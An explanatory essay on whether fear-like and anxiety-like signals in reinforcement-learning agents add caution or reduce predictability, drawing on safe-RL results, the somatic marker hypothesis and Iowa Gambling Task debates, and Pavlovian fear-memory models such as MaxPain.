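# Fear-like and anxiety-like signals in artificial agents: do they add caution or reduce predictability?

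## What is an affect-like signal, and how would we know that it made an agent cautious?

An affect-like signal is a quantity inside an artificial agent that evaluates the agent's situation and changes how the agent learns or acts, as fear or mood does in an animal. Researchers have put such signals into simulated animals and robots since the late 1990s, and more recently into driving systems, often in the hope that an agent with something like fear will do less damage. The suffix "-like" comes from the study of animals. Paul and Mendl (2025) explain in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* that "fear-like" leaves open whether the animal has a conscious experience. Similarly, the effect of an affect-like signal on behaviour does not settle whether an artificial agent feels anything.

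*Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, by Girard, Filliat and colleagues, describes a simulated robot from 2006 with a very simple affect-like signal, a number called Fear. The robot also had a crude metabolism. It had to collect "potential energy" in one kind of place and convert it into usable energy in another, and a full charge lasted 33 minutes. To plan a route, it scored each of 36 directions by how near a needed resource lay that way, weighted by the size of the need. It then computed how near the dangerous area on its map lay in each direction, multiplied that by Fear, and subtracted the result, which lowered the scores of directions that led towards danger.

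In one experiment, the robot could reach two supplies of potential energy, and the nearer one lay behind the dangerous area. Fear stayed at 0.2 throughout. The robot took the longer, safe route in 18 of 20 runs when its store was half full, but went past the danger in 13 of 20 when its store was down to a tenth. When the experimenters removed the dangerous area, it always went to the nearer supply.

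The experiment counted routes, not injuries, so it doesn't show whether Fear prevented any harm, even though the robot seemed cautious when it had energy to spare. An onlooker would also have had trouble predicting the route, because the robot, the map and the danger looked the same in both sets of runs and only the energy store differed. Even an onlooker who could read the energy store and always guessed the more common route would have been wrong in 2 of 20 runs in one condition and 7 of 20 in the other.

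### How an agent learns

The designers of that robot set its Fear by hand. Most agents in this field instead learn by a kind of trial and error called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*; the world then moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its *policy*. The agent learns by searching for a policy with a high *return*, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

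*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses a task small enough to follow by hand. A cleaning robot on an 8 by 8 grid gets a reward of 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and it loses 1 for breaking a vase. The discount factor is 0.95, so an exit ten steps ahead is worth about 0.6 now.

The agent keeps an estimate of the *value* of each action in each state, written Q(s, a): the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate. In the standard rule, which Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) set out in their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*,

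new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the outcome and the estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate, and for the cleaning robot it is 0.1. Suppose that all estimates start at zero and that nothing of value lies beyond a certain vase. The first breakage moves the estimate for that action to −0.1, the second to −0.19, and ten breakages bring it to about −0.65. A slightly negative estimate is enough to deter the agent if its other options stand at zero, but if some reward near the vase has already raised the estimate, the agent has to do the harm several times before it learns to avoid it. This is much of the reason for wanting a faster warning signal.

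The agent must also *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. At first, the cleaning robot moves at random in one step out of ten. A random step next to a vase can break the vase, however well the robot has learned.

With two patches of dirt, the cleaning task has only 256 states, so a table can hold all the values. No table can hold a value for every possible camera image, so the learner in that case is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes in the state and outputs estimated values or an action. Each correction changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for states the agent has never visited. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that networks converge as tables do, because the target of learning moves while the network learns and errors feed into later estimates. As a result, the same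 program can end up with different policies when started from different random numbers.

### Harm as a budget, and uncertainty as ignorance

The vases show the simplest way to discourage harm, a negative reward. The designer must then decide how much dirt a vase is worth (two patches, in this case). A *constrained decision problem* avoids that exchange rate by keeping a separate count of harm, the cost:

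maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the budget. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) study in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the budget is 25 units of cost for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Many algorithms enforce the budget by penalizing the agent by λ per unit of cost and raising λ while the cost exceeds the budget. However, the budget limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 episodes out of 100 and has a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the budget of 25. Some researchers therefore prefer CVaR, which is the average over a given fraction of cases with the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

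R and C are both expectations about a world that the agent only partly knows. Some of its uncertainty comes from chance, as with a fair die, and will never go away. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the agent's lack of experience and shrinks as the agent gains more. A common way to estimate it is to train several models of the world on slightly different samples of the same experience and measure how far their predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful but diverge in an unfamiliar corridor, so the size of the divergence can serve as a warning. The warning is imperfect because models with similar training can also make the same mistake.

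### Where the signal enters

Moerland and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents. Across these papers, researchers attached emotions to almost every part of the learning loop, and three of those parts matter for safety.

The signal can enter the reward or the learning target. The designer adds an internally computed term to the environment's reward, so that a frightening state lowers the total even when nothing bad has happened there yet. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) does this. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the agent maximises task performance while keeping its average fear under a bound, which is the constrained problem again with fear in place of cost. What the agent learns this way stays in its value estimates or its policy, so it can keep avoiding a place after the signal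 has dropped to zero.

The signal can instead act at the moment of choice, as it does in the 2006 robot. If Fear is set to zero, the robot's next plan ignores the danger. Moerland and colleagues also describe a social robot, Maggie, whose state includes fear, so it learns one set of action values for when fear is present and keeps others for when it is not.

Finally, the signal can change the settings of learning and control, such as the learning rate, the discount factor or the randomness of the agent's choices. The effect may not match the word "fear". In one surveyed system, by von Haugwitz and others, the discount factor is one minus fear, so a more fearful agent gives less weight to distant disasters. A disaster ten steps ahead counts for 60 per cent of its full value at a fear of 0.05, and for about a tenth of one per cent at a fear of 0.5. Williams and others named their signal only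 after seeing what it did. They trained a small network to adjust the settings of a navigating robot, found that one of its units responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down, and then called that unit "fear". The signal can also trigger a change of controller or behaviour. In two of the surveyed systems, high frustration switches the robot from one behaviour to another, and a fear signal could similarly pass control to a slower planner or to a person.

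Some artificial emotions are only displays, not affect-like signals in the sense used here. For example, the "Insight" signal of Hilpert and colleagues averages the size of the last few corrections to a robot's value estimates to show a human teacher that the robot is learning. It has no effect on the robot's own learning.

### More than a penalty?

A penalty for broken vases would also keep a robot away from vases, so we need to say how an affect-like signal differs from a penalty. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, draws a distinction between emotional states and reflexes that is useful here. The knee-jerk reflex has one kind of cause and one effect, whereas fear has many causes (a tiger, a person with a gun, or the anticipation of either) and many effects, from hiding to flight to defence. Fear also comes in degrees and lasts for a while. An ordinary penalty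 resembles the reflex, because one event produces one correction. An affect-like signal in the full sense combines many dangers into one quantity, may outlast its trigger, and may alter several processes at once, such as speed, exploration and planning. Paul and Mendl distinguish emotion-like states, which follow single events, from mood-like states, which build up over many.

By this standard, the 2006 robot's Fear parameter barely qualifies. It is a constant that stands for one kind of danger, and it evaluates something only when multiplied by the nearness of that danger. Conversely, the penalty weight λ in constrained learning has some affect-like properties, but nobody calls it anxiety. It rises after a run of violations, stays up for a time and makes the agent more reluctant, although it acts only during training and on a single count of harm. The difference between affect-like signals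 and other signals therefore seems to be one of degree. Anyone who claims that fear makes an agent safer needs to explain which extra property is responsible: the pooling of dangers, the persistence, or the breadth of effect.

### Caution and inhibition

An agent shows *caution* if it causes fewer harmful events at a comparable level of task success. If it causes fewer only because it does less of everything, it shows *inhibition*, not caution. Avoidance alone is weak evidence of caution. As *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that is penalized for threat will avoid it, and one that gives harm too much weight may freeze or repeat itself.

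Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that milder forms, such as a self-driving car creeping across an intersection, begin much earlier. It cites one experiment with a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

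An inhibited agent can look safe if we compare only costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that, on a task called Goal, a reference method had a final cost of 20.70 and a reward of 23.50, while a rival method, RLSF, had a cost of 8.20 and a reward of 5.78. RLSF's cost was 60 per cent lower, but its reward was 75 per cent lower, so it did more harm per unit of reward (1.42 against 0.88). Tetteh and Fleming found a worse case on a navigation task, where three standard algorithms earned a return of about 25 at a mean cost of 47 to 52, roughly twice the budget. A fourth, CPO, met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but it had nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of only 2.9, and its worst tenth of episodes still averaged a cost of 139, higher than for any of the other three.

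There is no agreed figure for how much return an agent can lose before its return stops being "comparable", and there probably should not be one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) observe in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning methods, that high reward typically comes with more unsafe behaviour, so an agent must give up some reward to stay within its safety limit. Lower return can therefore reflect sensible caution rather than inhibition, as when a driver slows down for a bend and arrives later. It is sensible to report return and harm together, and to check whether an agent without the signal could be equally safe while losing less return.

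It also matters when the harm occurs. A signal that teaches a robot to avoid stairs after a thousand falls is of little use outside a simulator. Yet the agent starts without knowing the true dynamics of its environment, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expected reward and expected cost in the constrained problem under those dynamics. Tomilin and colleagues count violations during training as well as in the finished policy, and they study whether safe behaviour transfers. Transfer is a particular worry for fear because a signal learned in one place may not occur in another, or it may generalise too broadly. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes simulated foragers that, after one catastrophic failure, avoid food that merely resembles the food that harmed them.

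The agent without the signal must also have the same information as the agent with it. Moerland and colleagues report that most papers that measured learning found some benefit from emotion. But in two of the projects they discuss, the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance from the goal that the ordinary agent lacked, and that alone might explain the gain. They also found no test scenario that other researchers had reproduced.

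### Predictability

*Predictability* is how well an observer can foresee the agent's action from what the observer can see. It is separate from caution, since a robot that never moves is perfectly predictable. One sign of low predictability is variation between training runs, and a fear signal that helps in one run out of three has not made the method safe. Tomilin and colleagues checked how many runs a trustworthy comparison needs. The margins of error narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten.

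Sensitivity to settings is another symptom, and every affect-like signal adds at least one more weight to set. The 2006 robot showed this sensitivity in a case where Fear played no part. It could head for a supply it remembered or a new one it could see. With a weight of 0.65 on planning, it chose the remembered supply in 13 of 15 runs. When Girard and colleagues lowered only that weight, to 0.45, it chose the new supply in 13 of 15.

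The most typical symptom of affect is different behaviour in situations that look the same from outside. In *The Irrational Machine*, the weight an agent puts on risk can jump after a bad outcome and then decay. As the weight changes, the agent may switch between a short risky route and a long safe one from the same physical position. Entropy, which measures how widely an agent's choices spread, can quantify this switching. The 2006 robot also made opposite choices in one place, but it did so because of hunger, which an energy gauge would have shown, whereas a decaying memory of a past shock leaves no outward trace. An overseer who could read the weight might still foresee the switch. That depends on *transparency*, meaning how far an overseer can read the internal causes of the agent's actions. An agent can be transparent to its programmers but unpredictable to the people who share a room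 with it.

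## Does emotion help people make better decisions under risk?

Emotion seems to make people more careful, which is one reason to expect an affect-like signal to do the same for an agent. The best-known version of this idea is the somatic marker hypothesis, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed to explain the behavior of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that these patients had normal intelligence, language, memory and logic, but could no longer plan a working day and chose friends, partners and projects that led them to lose money and social standing. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review, recounts that one of them, EVR, did as well as healthy people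 or better on most laboratory tests of reasoning.

The patients were also emotionally flat. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa showed them pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes while recording skin conductance, a rough measure of arousal that rises with sweating. The patients reacted normally to a loud noise but not to the pictures. No intellectual defect seemed to explain their bad choices, so Damasio proposed that the emotional defect did.

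A *somatic marker* is a bodily reaction that past outcomes have attached to an option. Suppose a man once lost his savings in a business with a friend. On Damasio's account, his ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of deal and the sick feeling that followed. When he gets a similar offer, he recalls the facts, and the link brings back the feeling, either in the body itself (the "body loop") or only in the brain's map of the body (the "as-if body loop"). The feeling marks the imagined outcome as bad. He may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may bias him unconsciously. Either way, he can drop the option early and reason only about the others. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and he has to either reason through every one, which is slow and error-prone, or choose on impulse.

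In an artificial agent, this would be a signal that acts at the moment of choice, like Fear in the 2006 robot, but experience would set its strength. The signal would attach to an option and its imagined outcome, whereas Pavlovian fear learning attaches fear to a cue.

### The card game

Standard tests did not pick up the patients' problem, so the Iowa group devised one that did. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player does not know how long the game will last. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the first ten cards of each deck:

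| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250, $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50, five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on the tenth card | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay $100 a card but cost $1,250 every ten cards, an average loss of $25 a card. Decks C and D pay $50 a card but cost $250 every ten cards, an average gain of $25 a card. A player who chose at random would roughly break even. At first, however, the bad decks, A and B, look better. After eight cards, deck B is $800 ahead and deck D only $400.

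In the group's first study, from 1994, 44 healthy people sampled all the decks, then gradually moved to C and D, settling on them about halfway through. Six patients kept returning to A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. A second study also measured skin conductance. Healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients sweated when they lost money, but not in anticipation.

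Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then tested whether the bodily response or the knowledge came first. They interrupted ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what they knew and felt about the game. On average, the healthy players reported a hunch at about card 50 and understood the game by about card 80. Their anticipatory sweating and their preference for the good decks both seemed to begin before the hunch. In these small samples, three of the healthy players never worked the game out but still played well, while three of the patients worked it out but still played badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people to good choices before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

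### Which came first?

The claim that good choices precede knowledge has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open-ended questions had missed much of what the players knew. They gave the task to two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions. The other rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if limited to one from then on. Maia and McClelland also judged each choice by what that player had seen so far. This seems fairer, since someone who has drawn eight cards from deck B has good reason to like it.

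When Maia and McClelland asked players the questions from the 1997 study, they found the same pattern as that study. When they asked their own questions, most players could identify one of the two best decks at every interruption, starting at card 20. Players identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly everyone who chose well could also say which decks were better. Maia and McClelland added that the 1997 evidence for good play before any hunch was not statistically significant.

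Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory was about emotion, conscious or not, and that a marker could help even a player who knows the odds. Their evidence was the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, and object that it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making. That may be so, but the hypothesis could still help explain why people choose options they know are bad for them.

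Exploration could explain the gap between what healthy players know and what they choose. Maia and McClelland (2005) pointed out that a sensible player, like a learning agent, sometimes has to try a deck that looks worse. They also reanalysed their data and found that by card 50, at least 80 per cent of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa group had no statistically significant evidence of stronger responses to the bad decks before that point.

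*Emotion-based learning*, a review more sympathetic to Damasio, argues that Maia and McClelland's questionnaire captured what players could calculate but not how they felt about the decks. Maia and McClelland also did not record skin conductance, so they could not compare when knowledge and bodily responses emerged in the same person. Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded both in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*. Most of their 32 postgraduates knew enough to play well after about 40 cards, and up to then their skin conductance had not differed between good and bad decks.

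### What does the sweating mean?

A signal that arrives late could still help. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled results from 20 studies of healthy players in two analyses. The first covered 15 studies and 1,147 players, and nearly all of these studies measured how much more players sweated before bad decks than before good ones. Players who scored higher on this measure chose better (r = 0.22), so the signal accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between players. The second analysis, of eight studies and 678 players, found that people do sweat more before bad decks, but the effect is small (r = 0.10), and Simonovic and colleagues think publication bias has probably inflated it. The two largest effects, 0.73 and 0.77, came from experiments with 12 players each.

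A single study of 445 people, many of them finance professionals, carries 40 per cent of the weight in the first analysis and 68 per cent in the second. Reviewers disagree about what it found. Simonovic and colleagues entered a correlation of +0.21 between anticipatory response and performance, using data from the study's authors. Xu and Huang (2020), in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, take the same study to show that stronger anticipatory responses were associated with worse performance. Leaving the study out would barely change the pooled figure of 0.22, but reversing the sign of its correlation would cut it to roughly 0.05.

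It is also unclear what the sweating represents. In the standard game, the bad decks have larger wins and losses as well as a worse average. Tomb and others separated the two by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Dunn and colleagues report that players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them. This suggests that skin conductance follows the size of the stakes. The Iowa group answered that markers can also be positive. Maia and McClelland objected that if sweating can mark a deck as either good or bad, the player needs some further signal to tell which, and nobody had found one.

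A more direct test is to study people whose brains get little feedback from their bodies. Dunn and colleagues describe two such studies. In one, patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck played as well as healthy people. In the other, six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that abolishes many automatic bodily responses, played better than the comparison group. Defenders can reply that some feedback remained, or that the as-if loop made up for what was missing. Dunn and colleagues reasonably worry that these two replies would leave almost no result that could refute the hypothesis. Still, an artificial agent's signal would be entirely as-if, so these results count more against the bodily part of the theory than against the part an engineer might borrow.

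Nearly all of this evidence comes from one card game, and results from other tasks have not supported the hypothesis any better. In three studies, Wright and Rakow had people decide how far to pump up a balloon. They found little sign that bodily reactions shaped the decisions, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several further tests on a choice task with shifting payoffs, and none supported the hypothesis.

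### Healthy players and the worst deck

Healthy players, the standard of good judgement so far, are an imperfect one. According to Dunn and colleagues, around 20 per cent of healthy adults prefer the bad decks. Some of these players have normal anticipatory responses, and the Iowa group classed them, after the fact, as risk-takers who override their markers.

Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025), in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, give a recent example of this variability. They split 42 psychology students at the median score. The better half took about 65 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and the worse half took only about 40. After the game, they startled the students with bursts of noise while the students looked at pictures, and measured how hard they blinked. Better players blinked less strongly, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.39 depending on the kind of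 picture. The startle reflex is stronger when people feel bad, so one reading is that players in a positive mood relied more on their intuition, and that this helped. However, because the startle test came after the game, an hour of losing could have made the worse players anxious. The noise was also unrelated to the decks, so the reflex is closer to a measure of general anxiety than to a somatic marker. The study does not support the idea that more anxious players are more careful.

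Chiu and colleagues found a more specific weakness when they counted the cards taken from each deck in Maia and McClelland's data. Players who answered the original questions took an average of 14.4 cards from deck A and 27.0 from deck B, while those given the newer questionnaire took 14.5 and 22.0. Both decks lose the same amount on average, but A imposes a penalty on half its cards and B on only one in ten, and people seem to respond more to how often they lose than to how much. Players who answered the original questions did not choose deck B significantly less often than either of the good decks.

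Chiu and colleagues conclude that there is probably no such thing as a foresighted strategy under uncertainty, whether based on emotion or knowledge. This goes too far, because the two groups took 59 and 64 cards from the good decks, compared with the 50 expected by chance. But whatever mixture of feeling and knowledge guided these healthy people, they avoided deck A, which has frequent moderate losses, much better than deck B, which has rare large ones. This matters a great deal to designers who hope that fear will prevent rare catastrophes, since they would want stronger avoidance of deck B.

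### Why the patients fail

The hypothesis rests mainly on the patients. The Iowa group diagnosed them with "myopia for the future", meaning that without markers they go for the immediate $100 and ignore the later penalty. Maia and McClelland noticed that any penalty in this game comes with the same card as the $100. Even a player who cares only about the next card should therefore avoid a deck whose next card loses $25 on average.

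They suggest instead that the patients have trouble with *reversal learning*, or giving up a response that used to be rewarded. The learning rule from the previous section shows which preference has to be reversed. If each card is a complete task, all estimates start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1, eight cards from deck B raise its estimated value to about $57, against $28 for deck D. The ninth card, with its net loss of $1,150, lowers the estimate for B to about −$64. A learner that acts on its estimates then leaves deck B, without any marker. According to Bechara and colleagues' 2005 reply, the patients also leave, but they return sooner and more often than healthy players. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and others, patients with damage in the same general area could say that the rule had changed but kept responding to the old one.

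Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a winning streak. Maia and McClelland report that the patients did about as well as healthy people on this version. This is a problem for Damasio's account, because the reordered game still has uncertain payoffs and decks that lose in the long run, so patients without markers should have failed it too.

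Bechara and colleagues answered that reversal itself needs an emotional "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland replied that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Damage to the relevant parts of the striatum also impairs reversal, so signals from the body seem unnecessary. Nobody had done the lesion studies that would distinguish the two accounts. On either account, the patients have trouble when an option that looked good turns bad, which is a narrower deficit than a general inability to handle risk.

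Performance on the game also depends on ordinary memory. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy people played a harder version of the game while holding a string of digits in mind. They made worse choices and did not develop normal anticipatory responses. Inferring an emotional deficit from a poor score is therefore risky.

### When the patients do better

A lack of fear can help in some situations. Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers hit the ice, braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake and drove across calmly.

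Shiv, Loewenstein, Damasio and colleagues (2005) turned this anecdote into an experiment in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*. Each participant received $20 and made 20 decisions. In each round, they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so each dollar bet returned $1.25 on average. Someone who bet every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

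Fifteen patients with damage to emotion circuits (the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the insular or somatosensory cortex) invested in 84 per cent of rounds. Nineteen healthy people invested in 58 per cent, and seven patients with damage elsewhere in 61 per cent. The difference was largest after a loss, when the patients with damaged emotion circuits still invested 85 per cent of the time, the healthy people 41 per cent and the other patients 37 per cent.

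The first group also earned more, averaging $25.70 against $22.80 for the healthy people and $20.07 for the other patients, but these differences were partly luck. A person who invests in a fraction p of the rounds finishes with 20 + 5p dollars on average, which is $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00 for the three groups, in the same order. Better decisions explain less than half of the gap between the first group and the healthy people, and the other patients earned less than the healthy people because of bad luck. The investment rates are better evidence, and they show a clear effect.

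All 15 of these patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, so the same kinds of brain damage were associated with worse choices in that game and better choices in the other. How do the games differ?

A reversed card game run by the Iowa group provides evidence against the idea that the patients are simply more willing to take risks. That idea could explain both earlier results, because taking risks loses money in the original card game and makes money in the investment game. It would also mean that emotion doesn't improve judgment in either game. But in the reversed game, the good decks carried heavier penalties up front and even larger rewards, so people who merely minded losses less should have done well. Patients with ventromedial damage did badly.

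A better answer, I think, is unavailable from boldness alone and has to do with what a loss teaches.

A player can learn about deck B from the $1,250 penalty and avoid the deck from then on. A lost coin toss gives the player nothing to learn, because the odds were known in advance and each toss is independent. In the terms of the previous section, the card game involves a lot of epistemic uncertainty, whereas the investment game involves only chance. Shiv and colleagues draw a similar contrast between unknown and known odds, though they leave open whether it explains their result. If it does, an aversive signal helps when a harm carries information about an option that the agent can avoid in future, but makes the agent lose money when it leads the agent to turn down bets it already knows have good odds.

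Two games that differ in so many ways cannot establish this. Neither game involves ruin. Nobody can go bankrupt on 20 one-dollar bets, so refusing a favourable one is a small mistake. When a single loss would kill someone or end the game for good, declining a bet with a positive average payoff can be right even if the odds are known.

### From patients to agents

The poor choices of people with damaged emotion circuits do not show that agents without emotion must also choose badly. Removing part of a brain shows, at most, what that brain relies on, not whether adding a similar part would improve a system with a different design. The patients' most striking symptom is that they know which deck is bad and choose it anyway. A standard reinforcement-learning agent has no such gap between knowledge and action, because it takes the action with the highest estimated value except when exploring.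 When it does harm, the cause is usually a wrong estimate or exploration. A marker that learned from the same outcomes at the same speed would be wrong in the same situations. To add anything, it would have to learn faster, last longer or generalise better than the value estimates do.

Damasio's argument that emotion narrows down the options is more promising for engineers, but the card game hardly tests it because four decks leave little to narrow down. A planning agent may face millions of possible action sequences, and a signal that quickly discarded the dangerous ones could save a great deal of computation. However, the agent may never reconsider an option that was wrongly discarded. Whether the savings justify that risk cannot be determined from human lesion studies and has to be tested in agents.

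The human studies suggest how to set up such experiments. A designer could test the same agent on one task where the frightening option is bad and another where it is good, as the Iowa patients played both games. The tasks should also include a rare, very large harm, like the one in deck B, because healthy people did worst with that deck. If the agent turns down the frightening option every time, even with ample evidence that the option is safe and worthwhile, the signal has produced only inhibition.

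## When does a separate fear memory make learning safer?

A fear signal could outlast an agent's ordinary value estimates if the agent stored it apart from what it learns about reward. A standard reinforcement learner instead adds reward and punishment into one number at each step and learns from the sum. Suppose a place yields a reward of 0.2 on nine visits out of ten and an injury of −1 on the tenth. The average is +0.08 per visit, so the learner's estimate settles above zero and it keeps going back. This is the right policy if injuries heal and later gains make up for them, but not if injuries accumulate until the agent breaks down and can collect no further rewards. An agent that also kept a separate estimate of injury would put the expected injury at 0.1 per visit, however large the rewards became.

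Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed an algorithm of this kind, MaxPain. It learns best-case predictions of reward and worst-case predictions of punishment in parallel, and combines them to choose actions. Ordinary Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act well from the next step on, which an agent that is still exploring may not do. On a path to a cliff edge with a safe exit at every step, Q-learning gives a bad value only to the final step over the edge, because the agent could still take an exit after any earlier step. A worst-case learner values each step as if the agent will walk on and fall, so the bad value spreads back along the whole path and fades only with discounting. Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain explored much more safely early in learning, both in a grid world and in a delayed version of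 "mountain car", a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill.

### Two learners and a changing weight

MaxPain learns from consequences how much reward and how much harm to expect from each action, which is called *instrumental learning*. Animals also have a *Pavlovian bias*, an automatic tendency to withdraw when a cue predicts harm, whether or not withdrawing helps. This bias is useful near a hot stove but harmful when the animal has to move forward to reach safety. In one experiment, a quarter of the rats failed to avoid a shock because they froze at the warning signal instead of moving.

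Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, modelled how the two systems might work together. Their instrumental learner is the Q-learner described earlier, which learns from the full sum R of reward and punishment. Beside it, a Pavlovian learner receives only the punishment:

p = −min(R, 0)

A reward of 1 gives p = 0, and a pain of −0.1 gives p = 0.1. For each state, the Pavlovian learner estimates the discounted punishment to come:

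new V_p(s) = old V_p(s) + α × [p + γ × V_p(s′) − old V_p(s)]

This rule has no reward term, so rewards cannot lower the estimate. Mahajan and colleagues call the memory "un-erasable", which is a little strong. If a state stops being painful and leads only to harmless ones, each visit lowers its V_p by a tenth (α is 0.1), leaving about a third after ten visits. But an agent that avoids the state never makes those visits, so its V_p stays the same.

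The agent then gives each action a score, or propensity:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × V_p(s), if a is the withdrawal action

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a), for any other action

The weight ω runs from 0, for a purely instrumental agent, to 1, for a purely Pavlovian one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(ρ/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choices are, and it falls over training.

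In a state where advancing has a value of 0.6, withdrawing has a value of 0.2, and V_p is 0.3, an ω of 0.1 gives advancing a score of 0.54 and withdrawing a score of 0.21. When ω is 0.5, the scores are close, at 0.30 and 0.25. When ω is 0.9, withdrawing scores higher, with 0.29 against 0.06 for advancing, although the agent still estimates a higher instrumental value for advancing.

In the flexible version of the model, ω depends on how surprised the agent has been lately. Surprise is the size of δ, the bracketed difference between outcome and estimate in the Q-learning rule. The agent keeps a running average of it, Ω, and scales the result:

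new Ω = (1 − α_Ω × α) × old Ω + α_Ω × α × |δ|

ω = min(κ × Ω, 1)

Psychologists call this average Pearce-Hall associability. In the main simulation α_Ω is 0.6 and κ is 6.5, so each new surprise makes up 6 per cent of the updated average. The reasoning is that a newcomer should be cautious because its predictions are often wrong, and that its fear should fade as its predictions improve.

Ω starts at zero, so the agent has no fear on its first steps. Because |δ| ignores the sign of the surprise, pleasant surprises also raise fear. Starting from zero, ω rises to about 0.04 after a first painful step of −0.1, but to 0.39 after a first arrival at a goal worth 1. Ω therefore measures unpredictability in general, and it indicates danger only where the two occur together.

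### What the simulations found

The main simulation is a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, in the corner opposite the start, and a penalty of 0.1 for each painful square entered. One move in ten slips sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, averaged the results over 10 runs, and added up the pain and steps over all of learning.

Of the fixed weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 0.5 gave the least pain, but the agent needed more steps than with 0.1. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. The agent with a flexible weight had almost as little pain as the agent fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its weight started high, then fell and settled at 0.42.

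The failure at 0.9 reinforces itself. Q-learning passes value backwards from the goal one step at a time, and only along routes the agent travels. A very frightened agent seldom reaches the goal, so its value estimates for the squares leading there stay too low to offset the pull to withdraw. Each episode continues until the agent reaches the goal, and in the meantime sideways slips land it on painful squares. In a second grid, with three routes that differed in pain, the same reversal occurred at a higher weight. Pain fell as ω rose to 0.7, then increased again as the agent stayed on or near the longest route, which was painless.

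Raising ω strengthens fear, but the scoring rule also multiplies every instrumental value by 1 − ω. Far from danger, where V_p is near zero, an agent with ω at 0.9 therefore chooses as if its temperature were ten times higher. This extra randomness may also cause some of the agent's trouble, and it would make the agent harder for an observer to predict.

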